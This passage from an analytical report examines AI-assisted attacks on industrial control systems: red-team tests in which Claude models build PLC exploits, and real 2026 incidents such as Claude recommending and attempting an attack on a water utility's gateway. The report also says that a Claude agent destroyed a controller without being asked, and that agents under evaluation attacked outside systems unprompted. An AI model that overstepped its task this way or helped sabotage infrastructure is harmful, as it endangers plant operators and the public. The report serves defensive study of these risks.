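Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed a lot of help. When the researcher asked it to find the overflow, it pointed to a different possible bug, which Forescout set aside because it may be a separate, previously unknown flaw. In a later session, Claude misread the relevant code and produced an exploit that didn't work, though its notes helped in the next session. Claude eventually crashed the PLC, which confirmed that the known flaw was there.

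Getting from a crash to control took much longer. The model tested wrong hypotheses and studied unrelated code, and several sessions reached the limit on how much text it could handle at once. The researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.6 with a larger limit, showed it where the overflow happened, and told it to ask for help when it was unsure about the firmware. Claude and the researcher then examined parts of the firmware together until Claude worked out that the controller's normal processing was erasing the planted code before it could run.

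Claude found a way to prevent this, then went from code that did nothing to two working programs in 12 minutes. Each program made the PLC send network messages that the device's manufacturer never intended.

The final stage cost $535.74 in model fees, and the session lasted 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days. Both figures leave out the earlier work of confirming the flaw. The cost also excludes the researcher's pay, which would have added about $850 for someone who sat through the whole session at an assumed $100 an hour. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have finished sooner and more cheaply without AI.

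An expert who could do the work alone gained nothing obvious from Claude, but few people have that expertise. The test didn't measure what someone with less of it could have achieved, so the concession doesn't show that AI adds little. The models were also not the strongest available. By April, Claude Opus 4.6 had already fallen behind Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. A newer model would probably need less steering, but we won't know how much less until someone repeats the experiment.

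The cost per attack could also be far lower than the cost of this experiment. An attacker who has adapted an exploit to one model of PLC can try it on every controller of that model running the same firmware. If a hundred of them were reachable, $535.74 would come to about $5 each. The attacker could also buy a PLC to practice on, so that no plant operator would see the crashes and failed attempts.

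### The destroyed controller

After these successes, Forescout asked Claude to plan an implant, a program that would stay on the PLC and accept commands from outside. Claude wrote and tested increasingly complex programs while exploring the PLC's memory. One program wrote to an area connected to the permanent storage, and the PLC never worked again.

Nobody had asked the AI to break the controller, and this is the only lasting damage to equipment reported from any of the four tests. An attacker trying to stay hidden inside a plant would consider a broken controller a failure, since staff would soon investigate, but it might satisfy one who only wanted an outage. In the imaginary town, the engineer would have to find and program a replacement PLC, which would take her far longer than restoring an altered stop level. An inept attacker with an AI agent could therefore cause a longer disruption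 than intended.

The accident is also relevant to plants that use AI agents for their own maintenance or security testing. Forescout considers mistakes by authorized agents on physical systems a more immediate risk than agents deciding by themselves to attack those systems. Claude was doing what the researcher had asked when it destroyed the PLC. Booz Allen's rule that a person must approve physical actions might not have prevented this, because the reviewer would have had to recognize that a test that looked routine would overwrite permanent storage.

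### An emulated attack on a water plant

The earliest of the four tests was a defensive exercise. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how PNNL used Claude Sonnet 4 in the summer of 2025 for adversary emulation, which means reproducing a particular attack or a particular attacker's methods to see whether a network's defenses would stop or detect them. The target was a model of a water treatment plant that combined computer systems with a simulated physical process. PNNL operates it for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

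The researchers built a harness that turned plain-language instructions into chains of attack steps. They also wrote tools for some common actions in advance, so that Claude did not have to work out each command. PNNL estimates that this cut the time to reconstruct an attack from several weeks to three hours.

If several weeks means at least two working weeks, Claude was more than 25 times as fast as a person. But this compares a run of the finished system with an estimate of human work, and the three hours presumably exclude the time spent building the harness and its tools. The system therefore saves time mainly for laboratories that use it many times. Teams doing adversary emulation probably would, because defenders want to repeat the attack after every change to their network. If each attempt takes three hours instead of weeks, a team can test a new firewall rule the same day, adjust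 it, and try again, rather than testing it once or never.

Claude also showed some initiative. One of the tools, meant to bypass a Windows feature that asks for permission before a program makes important changes, sometimes failed. In one run, Claude recognized the failure and switched to a different published method. Booz Allen's models did something similar a year later with much less human preparation.

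Anthropic sells access to Claude, so it has an interest in showing that defenders benefit from it, but it acknowledges that better models will help attackers too. PNNL's harness rapidly reproduces attacks on a model plant, and such a system could also help someone rehearse an attack on a real one. Defenders have an advantage because they know their own network and can build an accurate copy of it, while an attacker would first have to find out what the plant contains.

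### Comparing the four tests

The table's novelty column uses the five-level scale. Exploiting a flaw already published for the same product falls below level 1.

| Test | Equipment | Autonomy | Novelty level | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Cooling Tower, April and May 2026 | Simulated industrial control system | High: the agent worked alone, starting inside the network | Probably below level 1, on a range designed around an attack scenario | None, because the equipment was simulated |
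| Booz Allen's testbed, October 2026 | Real controllers, motor drive and robotic arm in a laboratory | Fairly high: the models chose their methods, and people approved physical actions and perhaps every exploit | Mostly below level 1, with level 3 possible for the routes as a whole | Controlled movement of a robotic arm |
| Forescout, WAGO experiment, September 2026 | One real PLC | Low: a researcher steered the model repeatedly | Below level 1, because an advisory already listed this PLC as vulnerable | Crashes, then accidental destruction of the PLC |
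| Anthropic and PNNL, summer 2025 | Model of a water treatment plant | Moderate: the model carried out requested attacks, partly with ready-made tools | Below level 1, because the aim was to reproduce attacks | None reported |

The scale slightly understates what Forescout's experiment achieved because it ranks only how new a flaw or technique is. Claude and the researcher mostly worked on turning a known flaw into a working exploit, which the scale doesn't count. While doing this, Claude also noticed a possible new bug, which would belong at level 2 if Forescout confirms it.

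In these tests, the novelty of an attack had little to do with its physical effect. Booz Allen's models moved a robotic arm largely with methods that a skilled engineer could have used. Forescout's work was the most technically difficult, but it produced only a few network messages and a broken PLC. In the near term, AI-assisted intruders are probably more of a threat to operators through default passwords than through anything in Forescout's experiment.

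### Safety systems and lasting damage

None of the four tests shows an AI model defeating a working safety system. Booz Allen's agent worked out the robotic arm's protected zones and limits before moving it, and the test's rules required the models to flag risks to safety-critical equipment. It is unclear whether the agent could have driven the arm past those limits, or what would have stopped it. Moving the arm safely is like starting the town's pump from a stranger's laptop. To flood the street, an intruder would also have to defeat the float switch, which no network command can reach.

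Some safety functions run on software that an intruder could reach. Forescout's own experts had earlier worked out how an intruder with the original WAGO exploit could get around the safety controls on a movable bridge. Forescout says this work required substantial expertise and effort. It shows that running code on a controller can give an attacker more power than sending ordinary commands. It is unclear whether an AI agent could do the same with little help, but Forescout's experience with the second PLC suggests that the models it used could not.

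The tests also don't show how much lasting harm an agent could do on purpose. Moving an arm once shows that the agent controlled it for a moment. To keep a factory closed for a week, an attacker would have to break something slow to replace, or keep interfering while the staff disconnected machines, restored settings and switched to manual operation. Forescout's dead PLC shows that an agent can destroy a controller by accident, but destroying a pump or a generator deliberately takes knowledge of the physical process.

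### Operators who are paying attention

In Booz Allen's laboratory, security tools flagged some of the models' activity, but the people involved knew it was a test and were there to approve the next step. AISI's range had no defenders. A real operator could unplug the gateway, call the engineer or send someone to the pump. Sixteen minutes is not much time for that, but some of the models' actions, such as taking over an entire screen, would be hard for an operator to miss.

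Deceiving an attentive operator would be much harder than taking over her display. If an intruder made the town's screen show a steady 4 meters while the tank overflowed, the reading would look wrong to an operator who knows the tank, because the level normally falls whenever the pump is off. A convincing fake would have to rise and fall with the pump and agree with the flow meters elsewhere in the system. Even then, a phone call from a resident with a flooded street would reveal the overflow. An AI model may well be able to produce readings that consistent, since it could study the tank's records first. But Booz Allen's model only raised the possibility of false readings, and measuring how long they would deceive operators would require a test with real operators.

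### Unfamiliar processes

The industrial systems in Booz Allen's test were unfamiliar, as Townsend's headline calls them, in the sense that nobody gave the models any documents about them. But if the devices were ordinary commercial products, their manuals and known weaknesses may well have been in the models' training data. It also helped that the agent could get the arm's limits of movement from the arm itself once it had access. A chemical plant, by contrast, might have a reactor designed for that site and modified over thirty years, with the reasons for its temperature limits recorded on paper or known only to a couple of employees. An agent could read every value in that plant's controllers and still not know which changes would be dangerous and which would only spoil a batch.

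To answer more of these questions, a test would need a working safety controller, operators who didn't know when the attack was coming, and a process whose documentation had never been online. The testers would also have to let the agent break things, which is expensive with real machinery and unacceptable at a plant that people depend on. Zero Energy took five months to build even without any machinery, so a test like this may take a long time to happen, and models could improve considerably before then.

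## How have real attackers used AI against infrastructure?

In 2026, the attackers who most clearly used AI against industrial sites did no known physical damage. Other attacks did cause physical damage, but nobody has publicly shown that AI played a part in them. In almost every industrial case where the method is public, the attackers relied on weak passwords, old flaws or controllers connected directly to the internet.

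### The Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into 11 Mexican government organizations and a municipal water utility, according to *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* by Dragos, an industrial security company. Another firm, Gambit Security, had recovered a large collection of material from the campaign and asked Dragos to help with the part about the utility, which handles water and drainage for the Monterrey area.

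Dragos' *AI in the Breach* analyzes more than 350 recovered items, mostly malicious scripts that AI had written. This evidence is unusually direct, because investigators can often examine only the traces an intruder leaves on a victim's computers and have to guess how much a model helped. Here they could tell that Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion and wrote the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models analyzed the collected data and wrote it up in Spanish.

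The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to gather information about what was on it. The attacker did not ask it to look for industrial systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between a plant's equipment and the office and has a web page for monitoring and controlling that equipment. Claude identified the gateway's purpose, rated it a valuable target and recommended attacking it.

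The web page required only a single password. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, made lists of likely passwords and ran two rounds of automated guesses, all of which failed. The attacker then went back to stealing data. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached any control system or could see what the plant was doing.

The utility had presumably chosen a password that wasn't on Claude's lists, and that may have been the gateway's only protection at that point. What the attacker could have done with a correct guess depends on how the utility had set up the gateway. Some installations let the office read plant data but not change anything.

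Dragos found the speed of the work more remarkable than the methods. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program with 49 modules for exploring networks, collecting passwords and moving between machines, and revised it whenever something failed. Another program, for controlling the compromised machines, went from basic to professional within two days. Dragos estimates that Claude did in hours what would traditionally have taken days or weeks. But the modules used published techniques, and the attempt on the gateway consisted of guessing passwords. Dragos concluded that AI had given the attacker no new industrial capability.

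That conclusion is more believable because Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks and would have gained more from reporting that an AI had invented new ways to attack a water plant. Its advice that firewalls and passwords are no longer enough without monitoring deserves more caution, because it favors the company's own product and a password seems to have worked in this case.

Claude's most important contribution was probably noticing the gateway. Someone stealing government records may not know what an industrial gateway is, and could easily overlook one among hundreds of servers. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, an alert from the American water sector's information-sharing body, warns that AI increases the number of attackers who can target industrial systems. Thieves and extortionists break into office networks far more often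 than industrial specialists do. If their AI agents routinely identify routes from those networks into industrial systems, utilities will face many more potential saboteurs, including some who broke in with no plan to attack the plant.

### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

In August 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts for breaking into Siemens S7 controllers, a widely used family of PLCs. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) gives the agencies' account of this activity and their view of its purpose. News reports tended not to distinguish between the two.

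According to the agencies, the attackers used internet scanning services to find exposed controllers and got into some that had default passwords or little protection. Their AI-generated scripts combined public information about known flaws with a freely available software library for communicating with Siemens equipment. The attackers disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools, and also read and wrote data blocks, the areas of memory where a controller keeps its working values. In the imaginary town, this would mean reading the pump's stop level and perhaps changing it.

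The agencies are inferring the attackers' purpose. They assess that the activity is "likely intended as persistent reconnaissance" and as preparation for disrupting infrastructure later. They think the attackers were testing their methods on particular controller models and learning about the sites where they might use them. That is a sensible reading, but criminals planning extortion, or someone testing a new tool, could also have read and written a few values. The advisory lists safety incidents and damaged equipment among the possible consequences of such access, but the agencies do not describe any plant where these had already happened.

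The agencies state as fact that AI was used but don't explain how they know. They may have recognized the style of the code, received information from an AI company or relied on secret intelligence, and an outsider can't check any of these. Infosecurity Magazine's headline, *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026), suggests more autonomy than the agencies described. According to the agencies, people chose the targets and used AI to write and improve the code.

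The agencies also say that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to write working attack scripts for industrial equipment. This is plausible for the Siemens scripts, which mostly sent commands the controllers were built to accept and used a public library to handle the communication. A model can do that sort of programming with much less help than Claude needed in Forescout's WAGO experiment, where an expert had to steer it through several sessions. The agencies' claim is much less certain for attacks like Forescout's.

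Worryingly, the list of targets includes the versions of one Siemens series built for safety systems. The agencies don't report that the attackers defeated a safety system. But if the attackers were preparing for later disruption, as the agencies believe, at least some of them may have been interested in disabling safety systems too.

The advisory does not name the attackers. The FBI and its partners had reported in July that an Iranian-affiliated group was targeting one of the same Siemens controller series. That group is an obvious suspect, but Siemens controllers are so common that two unrelated groups could easily choose them.

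### What the Iranian-linked group did with ordinary tools

The FBI and its partners have traced the Iranian-affiliated campaign against American PLCs to at least March 2026. They think it escalated in response to Iran's hostilities with the United States and Israel. In an earlier campaign that began in November 2023, CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, compromised at least 75 devices.

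The methods in the 2026 campaign were more damaging but hardly more unusual. In 2023, the group was known for putting an ideological message on operators' screens. In 2026, attackers copied project files from controllers before altering or deleting the logic in them. In the imaginary town, such a file would show a saboteur the stop level, the alarm level and how the pump responds to each.

Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) gives the most detailed attribution so far. On November 30, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, worked with Siemens to attribute to CyberAv3ngers a sustained campaign against water, wastewater and energy organizations in the United States and Britain. To prepare, the group spent 18 months assembling and rotating more than 65 rented servers equipped with commercial engineering software,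 according to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026). The group needed no custom malware. It probably used the same programs as the plants' own engineers, so its traffic could look like ordinary maintenance.

The attackers sometimes used an old software flaw. *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities*, by Tenable, which sells tools for finding vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in some Rockwell Automation controllers that lets an intruder bypass authentication. The flaw's catalog number dates from 2021, and Rockwell has no patch for it. CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws in March 2026, after confirming that Iranian-affiliated attackers had used it.

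In July, attackers hit American water systems, and more than 30 systems in Minnesota lost control of equipment within two days. The attackers got in without exploiting a conventional software flaw, according to TechRadar's *'We need to stop confusing compliance with security'*, which also gives the Minnesota figure. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* reported at the time that officials suspected hackers backed by Iran. Unit 42's later findings strengthen that suspicion but don't establish who was responsible for every attack.

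That same month, a small power plant in Britain went offline for four days. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) attributes the claim of an Iranian link to unnamed sources who spoke to The Telegraph. The British energy minister confirmed a cyber incident at a "small-scale energy generator" but didn't name the site, and the national power supply was not noticeably affected. Woollacott's *Iranian cyber attack on UK power plant 'should concern every organization'* (2026) reports that it was believed to be the first attack of its kind in Britain. Unit 42's finding that CyberAv3ngers targeted British energy organizations is consistent with this account but doesn't connect the group to this plant. Without a public account of how the attackers got in, nobody outside the investigation can say whether they used AI or a new flaw.

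### Refrigerators in France

In the most destructive of the 2026 attacks, on October 11, hackers raised the temperature of refrigerators and freezers at about 700 food shops in France, from supermarkets to butchers. Some units overheated and caught fire, according to *French officials suspect Iran is behind refrigerator hacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. One supermarket owner quoted in the report estimated the national cost at tens of millions of euros. A second wave in November hit more than 100 establishments across Europe and also affected refrigerators at French blood banks, where staff had to move some of the blood.

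France formally blamed Iran in November. MTPR's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026) reports that France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, based the attribution on the attackers' digital infrastructure, their connection to a propaganda outlet and traces of the Farsi language. ANSSI also said the attackers caused "moderate effects" at several small hydroelectric plants. French authorities linked the campaign to a unit called Shahid Kaveh, which the FBI and its partners list as another name for CyberAv3ngers. If both attributions are right, the same group was behind the American PLC campaign and the sabotage in France.

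Traces of a language are weak evidence because an attacker can plant them. Shared infrastructure is harder to fake, and Unit 42's independent work on the group's servers makes the overall case for Iranian involvement fairly strong. Iran routinely denies carrying out such operations.

Experts told Reuters the attack looked easy. The company behind many of the refrigeration units said several were obsolete or ran outdated firmware. The attackers also needed very little process knowledge, because warming a refrigerator spoils food in any shop, and the same change works at hundreds of sites. A chemical plant with a unique process would be a much harder target in this respect.

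The fires count as destruction of equipment, although the attackers may not have intended them. The French attack exploited poor protection, and hundreds of shops had the same weakness on the same night, so the damage was neither local nor small. This complicates a reassuring view that US Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin gave Congress in November. Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) summarizes his written testimony, which described past Iranian attacks as local incidents that did little harm to industrial sites with weak security.

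### Did the Iranian group use AI?

The Iranian-linked attacks are an imperfect example of what people can do without AI. ynet's *לא רק טילים וכטב"מים*, an Israeli news report that relays an Axios story of December 2, reports that researchers found CyberAv3ngers has begun building AI models into the infrastructure it uses for attacks. Analysts at the intelligence company Recorded Future found signs that the hackers use an open-source tool that connects a program to several AI models through one interface. Researchers also found possible links between the group's attack tools and servers running Claude.

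None of this shows that a model was used to carry out an attack, as the ynet report acknowledges. Ordinary software developers use the same kind of interface, and an attacker could use it to translate text or sort stolen files. The link to Claude is also only a possibility. But Iranian hackers have shown interest in AI before. In October 2024, OpenAI blocked accounts that it linked to Iranian hackers who had used ChatGPT to learn about industrial equipment and develop attack code.

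AI could have helped the attackers with the refrigerators in particular. Researchers at Claroty, an Israeli company that sells industrial security products, used AI to reproduce about half a year of research on industrial refrigeration systems in 28 minutes, according to ynet. The team was repeating its own research, so it already knew that there was something to find and roughly where it was. The result still makes it more plausible that a hacker could use AI to learn an unfamiliar controller quickly. An Israeli expert told NPR that he believed AI had helped the attackers do this, but nobody has published evidence for it.

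The group was already breaking into controllers in 2023, when AI models were far weaker and default or missing passwords were enough to get in. This is the best reason to think that AI was not essential. AI may since have made the group faster or helped it move to new kinds of equipment.

### AI in attacks outside industry

Criminals have gone further with AI in attacks on ordinary software. In 2026, Google's researchers reported an exploit that got past the second login check on an administration tool. It appears to be the first publicly reported zero-day exploit that attackers developed with AI. The researchers inferred the use of AI from the script's textbook-style notes and invented severity score.

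An attacker can remove this evidence in a few seconds by deleting the notes and the invented score, or can tell the model to leave them out. The known cases may therefore come mostly from careless attackers, and the real number of AI-developed zero-days in use could be much higher. A few human programmers also write textbook-style notes, but the invented score makes a human author less likely here.

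This type of flaw is relevant to a plant, even though the targeted tool was not industrial. Many utilities protect remote access with a second login check, so that a stolen password is not enough to get in. If the imaginary town's remote access gateway had a flaw like this one, an attacker could get past its login with only a clerk's stolen password.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign that targeted about thirty organizations and succeeded against a few. In mid-2026, AI agents under evaluation also attacked outside systems without anyone telling them to.

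### Novelty and harm in the known cases

The table places each case on the five-level novelty scale.

| Case | Evidence that the attackers used AI | Novelty level | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monterrey water utility, January 2026 | Strong: investigators recovered the scripts and could tell which model did what | Below level 1 at the gateway; level 3 possible for the route through the office network | Theft of data, with no sign of access to the plant |
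| Siemens S7 controllers, August 2026 | Agencies state it as fact but have not published their evidence | Below level 1 | Reading and writing of controller data |
| Iranian-affiliated PLC campaign and American water attacks, 2026 | Signs that the suspected group has access to models, but none that it used them in these attacks | Below level 1 | Disabled alarms, lost water pressure, flooding |
| British power plant, July 2026 | None published | Unknown | Four days offline |
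| French refrigerators, October 2026 | One expert's opinion, plus the suspected group's access to models | Probably below level 1 | Fires and spoiled food at about 700 sites |
| Zero-day reported by Google, 2026 | Moderate: the style and contents of the script | Level 2 | None reported on industrial equipment |
| Espionage reported by Anthropic, November 2025 | Strong: the attackers used Anthropic's own service | Mostly below level 1 | Intrusions at a few organizations |

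The 2026 attacks that flooded streets and started fires probably didn't use anything new. The attackers seem to have found equipment that its owners hadn't protected or, in some cases, didn't know was online. The most original method in the table had no reported effect on industrial equipment. This suggests that a shortage of new flaws isn't the main thing limiting attacks on infrastructure.

Figures from the security company Securin, reported by TechRadar, support the same conclusion. Advantech had the most critical vulnerabilities of the water equipment suppliers in Securin's study, yet none of those vulnerabilities appeared in CISA's catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Unitronics had only two relevant government advisories, but attackers compromised at least 75 of its controllers by exploiting default or missing passwords. Securin sells vulnerability management,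 so it has some interest in showing that official lists are incomplete, but less reason to exaggerate the role of bad passwords.

A SANS Institute survey also found that attackers' speed, scale and stealth had changed more than their ways in. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026), by the survey's author, describes the entry points as "largely the same ones from last year". The share of respondents naming internet-accessible devices as an initial way in rose from 33% to 44%, and 39% had seen automated scanning and exploitation of such devices. AI could make this worse by helping attackers identify obscure equipment they would once have skipped, much as Claude identified the gateway in Monterrey.

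The survey's most alarming figure is less convincing: 58% of respondents said they had seen adaptive malware designed to evade detection in industrial networks. In its investigations earlier in the year, Dragos found attackers relying on familiar weaknesses. Only 18% of respondents were very confident that their tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack, so many of those who reported adaptive malware may have been guessing. People answering a survey about AI threats may also be quicker to suspect AI.

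The public record overrepresents crude attacks, which is one reason not to conclude that new attack methods are harmless. People notice a flooded street or a burning freezer, but an intruder who used a zero-day to enter a power company quietly and is waiting to act would not appear in the table.

Attackers also choose the easiest targets. Simple methods worked in 2026 against exposed water systems and old refrigerators, but that is very little evidence that they would work against a refinery with good segmentation and no forgotten modems. An attacker may well need a flaw that nobody has patched to get into that refinery. In Monterrey, the attacker gave up on the plant after guessing passwords failed. A previously unknown flaw in the gateway's login page could have let the attacker in without a password.

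The Monterrey attacker used the models available in January 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. Faced with the same login page, an agent with its safeguards off and as persistent as the Astra models in AISI's Zero Energy test could have looked for a flaw in the gateway's software. It might not have found one, but the search would have been cheap, judging by Forescout's study of network stacks.

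For now, a script that tries default passwords is a greater threat to a utility with an exposed controller than a new class of vulnerability. Securin found 791 Rockwell controllers of a single model still reachable online on November 17, four months after the attacks in Minnesota. While so many remain exposed, most attackers have little reason to spend even a small sum on finding new flaws. They will have more reason as owners disconnect the controllers, because they will then have to get through a gateway to reach a pump.

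## Does AI supply the engineering knowledge that sabotage requires?

Once an intruder can send commands to a pump, the harder part is knowing which command will wreck it. Many specialists in industrial security think this difficulty is why destructive attacks have been so rare. AI models are trained on a great many manuals and engineering textbooks, so they may be able to give an attacker knowledge that would otherwise take years of working in the industry to learn.

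### Why so few attacks destroy anything

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* argues that process knowledge is the main barrier to sabotage. It draws on a review in which Kaspersky ICS CERT, the industrial security team of the Russian company Kaspersky, examined roughly forty attacks on industrial organizations from the second quarter of 2026. Most involved phishing, ransomware and other methods common on office networks, and only a handful reached machinery. Kaspersky's researchers described many recent attempts on industrial systems as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report 2025*, on a series of purely destructive attacks in Poland late that year, also notes that public reports rarely describe attacks affecting both IT and physical equipment.

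A lack of access doesn't seem to explain this. Between September and November 2025, the network security company Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read values from industrial devices at 14,426 addresses, according to Help Net Security. All the attempts to write values came from one machine. Many people can evidently reach such devices, but very few try to change anything on them.

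But attackers may hold back for reasons other than ignorance. Criminals usually want money, and a government that could wreck a power station may fear retaliation. The attacks on water systems and refrigerators came after the war between the United States and Iran began in February 2026. According to ynet, Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, sees a change in both the Iranian hackers' abilities and their willingness to use them. Some of the destruction in 2026 may therefore reflect a stronger motive rather than better knowledge. Attackers who clearly wanted to cause damage are a better test of the argument, because some succeeded and others failed.

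### An intruder in a food plant

In May 2026, an intruder destroyed part of the refrigeration system at a food plant in Israel. Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant* reports the findings of Profero, the Israeli firm that investigated. The intruder had entered the company's networks with remote access software disguised as a Microsoft update. Refrigeration engineers arrived expecting a mechanical failure, but found that someone had reprogrammed the controllers and changed the password to lock them out.

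The plant had two refrigeration systems. On the older one, the intruder changed only settings, which the engineers restored the same night. On the newer one, the intruder also erased the controller's configuration, so the engineers had to trace every wire in the electrical panel. The intruder then used the system's own valves to create conditions that damaged three compressors beyond repair. Relief valves opened and vented the refrigerant, which presumably prevented something worse. The plant stood idle for more than a week while engineers waited for parts from abroad, according to KJZZ's *A new cold war* (2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR.

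No malicious software ran on the controllers. Cooling Post and Help Net Security both conclude that the intruder understood refrigeration well enough to use ordinary commands to cause harm.

Profero's head, Omri Segev Moyal, gave NPR a different account. He said the attackers first tried simple things and then "started to bombard the system with different types of configurations" until a compressor failed. They tried so many so quickly that he thought AI had helped them. But attackers who knew which change would destroy a compressor wouldn't have needed to try so many. They may have known roughly what to aim at and found the rest by experiment.

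The speed is weak evidence of AI, since an ordinary script can also change settings faster than a person. But the experimenting matters whether or not a model was involved, because it suggests that an attacker with live access can partly replace knowledge with trial and error. How well this works depends on whether staff notice. To use invented numbers, suppose each experiment has a 5% chance of breaking something and a 20% chance of alerting the staff, who then stop the attack. The attacker has only a 20% chance of breaking something before being stopped. If the attacker works at night with the alerts disabled, and each experiment has only a 1% chance of alerting anyone, that chance rises to 83%. The intruder at the food plant did work at night and disable the alerts.

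### Malware that knew the vocabulary

ZionSiphon is malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. Its author meant it to raise chlorine levels and water pressure, but only if it was running on a computer in Israel. Because of a coding error, its location check failed even on computers there, and the malware deleted itself.

In an April 2026 analysis, the security company Darktrace thought a working version of the malware could have done real damage. Dragos' *ZionSiphon* disagrees and calls the malware a poor attempt to generate an industrial weapon with a language model. Fixing the faulty check would not have made the malware much more effective, because the configuration files it was supposed to alter are made up. Dragos thinks a model probably guessed their names.

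Nozomi Networks' *ZionSiphon* reaches a similar conclusion and explains why the attack on the controllers would also have failed. Many controllers store values in numbered, unlabeled slots, which each plant can arrange differently. The malware assigned a meaning to each number based on its size. In the imaginary town, a 5 could be the stop level in meters, a delay in seconds or the number of a pumping site. Even a correctly aimed command would have been limited by the equipment, because a pump designed to add two parts per million of chlorine to a plant's water can't add a thousand. Dragos and Nozomi Networks both sell industrial security and had little to gain by playing down a threat, which makes their assessment more convincing than Darktrace's.

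DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes the code as full of desalination terms but technically shallow, and considers help from a language model possible but unproven. Code like this is what one would expect if someone without industrial experience had asked a model for an attack and couldn't tell that the answer was wrong. But the sample has been circulating since 2025, so it is weak evidence of what models from late 2026 would produce.

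Knowledge of the machinery explains only part of the difference between ZionSiphon and the food plant attack, though Help Net Security attributes all of it to that knowledge. ZionSiphon's faulty location check was an ordinary programming mistake that any software developer could have made. The intruder at the food plant was also connected to the equipment and could adjust the attack as it went on, whereas DomainTools found that ZionSiphon had no channel through which its author could correct it.

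### False results for weapons engineers

The malware fast16 shows how much knowledge an attacker can apply to a single target. The security company SentinelOne published the first analysis of it in April 2026, although the malware's oldest parts date from about 2005. Fast16 altered the results of computer simulations that engineers use to test a design before building it, and did not interfere with machinery.

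Symantec's *Fast16* found that the malware interfered only with simulations of the type of explosion that sets off a nuclear weapon. Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* says the malware was probably meant to make engineers believe that sound designs were failing and waste time correcting them. David Albright, a physicist who studies nuclear programs, considers Iran the most likely target but does not rule out others, such as North Korea.

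The developers of fast16 had to understand the physics of a nuclear explosion and how two commercial simulation packages worked internally. They also supported up to ten versions of those packages, apparently adding each one as the engineers began to use it, which suggests a continuing source of intelligence about the target. At one point they added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers had noticed something odd and gone back to software they trusted. If so, even the victims saw signs of the tampering. Nobody outside the affected program knows how much delay it caused.

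AI helped people understand this malware's obscure code, but they still needed specialists to explain what it meant for the physical process. A SentinelOne researcher had found the sample in 2019 and spent years failing to decipher it. With AI, he and a colleague worked out that the code corrupted high-precision calculations, and they suspected that it targeted nuclear simulations. Symantec's analysts then established what the malware did, drawing on the expertise of Albright's institute.

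### Stuxnet, Ukraine and Triton

Stuxnet was in development at the same time as fast16. According to Zetter Zero Day, its American and Israeli developers tested the sabotage in the United States in early 2006, and President George W. Bush authorized the operation after seeing the results. The test reportedly used centrifuges of the same design as Iran's. A Dutch mole got the malware into the enrichment plant in 2007, and it stayed hidden for about three years. The developers wanted gradual damage that Iran's engineers could not explain, so they had to know how the centrifuges would fail and what normal readings looked like.

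The attack on Ukraine's power grid in December 2016 was less successful. Malware known as Industroyer or CRASHOVERRIDE opened circuit breakers at a substation near Kyiv and cut the power for about an hour. Its developers had written code for several of the protocols that grid equipment uses. They also needed a description of the particular site. According to Nozomi Networks, they kept this in a separate file to make the malware adaptable to its target. ESET, the Slovak security company that analyzed the malware, thought it very unlikely that anyone could have written and tested it without access to the same specialized equipment.

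Joe Slowik, then at Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers meant the blackout to be only the first stage. The malware also tried to disable devices that protect grid equipment from electrical faults, which could have led to physical damage when staff restored the power. A coding error made this part fail, and staff restored the substation by hand. Slowik inferred the attackers' aim from the code, but it explains why they put so much effort into an attack that cut power for only an hour.

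Triton, found at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, was the first known malware to target a safety instrumented system. The attackers had been in the company's network for years. They had to decipher an undocumented protocol, and they had probably obtained a similar safety controller to practice on. Investigators found the malware after a mistake caused the safety controllers to detect a fault and shut the plant down, as they were designed to do. Analysts generally think the attackers wanted to keep the safety system from responding to a later, more dangerous attack.

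An attacker who just wants to break something has a much easier task than the groups in these cases. Each group wanted a particular effect on a particular site, and at least two wanted to remain hidden until it happened. The cases therefore don't show that all sabotage requires a government, a laboratory and several years.

The French refrigerator attack of October 2026 shows how easy sabotage can be. The hackers misused the refrigeration systems' existing remote defrost function, according to Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems*. Kevin Tellier, an engineer at the security firm Synacktiv, said that "a 15-year-old kid could have done this".

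Attackers may also be able to practice on real targets instead of test equipment. Alex Orleans of the security firm Sublime Security told NPR, as MTPR reports, that the Iranian unit blamed for the French attacks had refined its methods on Israeli targets before attacking the same systems in the West. This approach suits attackers who don't mind being noticed. Stuxnet's developers needed their own centrifuges because a failed attempt in Iran would have exposed the operation.

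### Four parts of process knowledge

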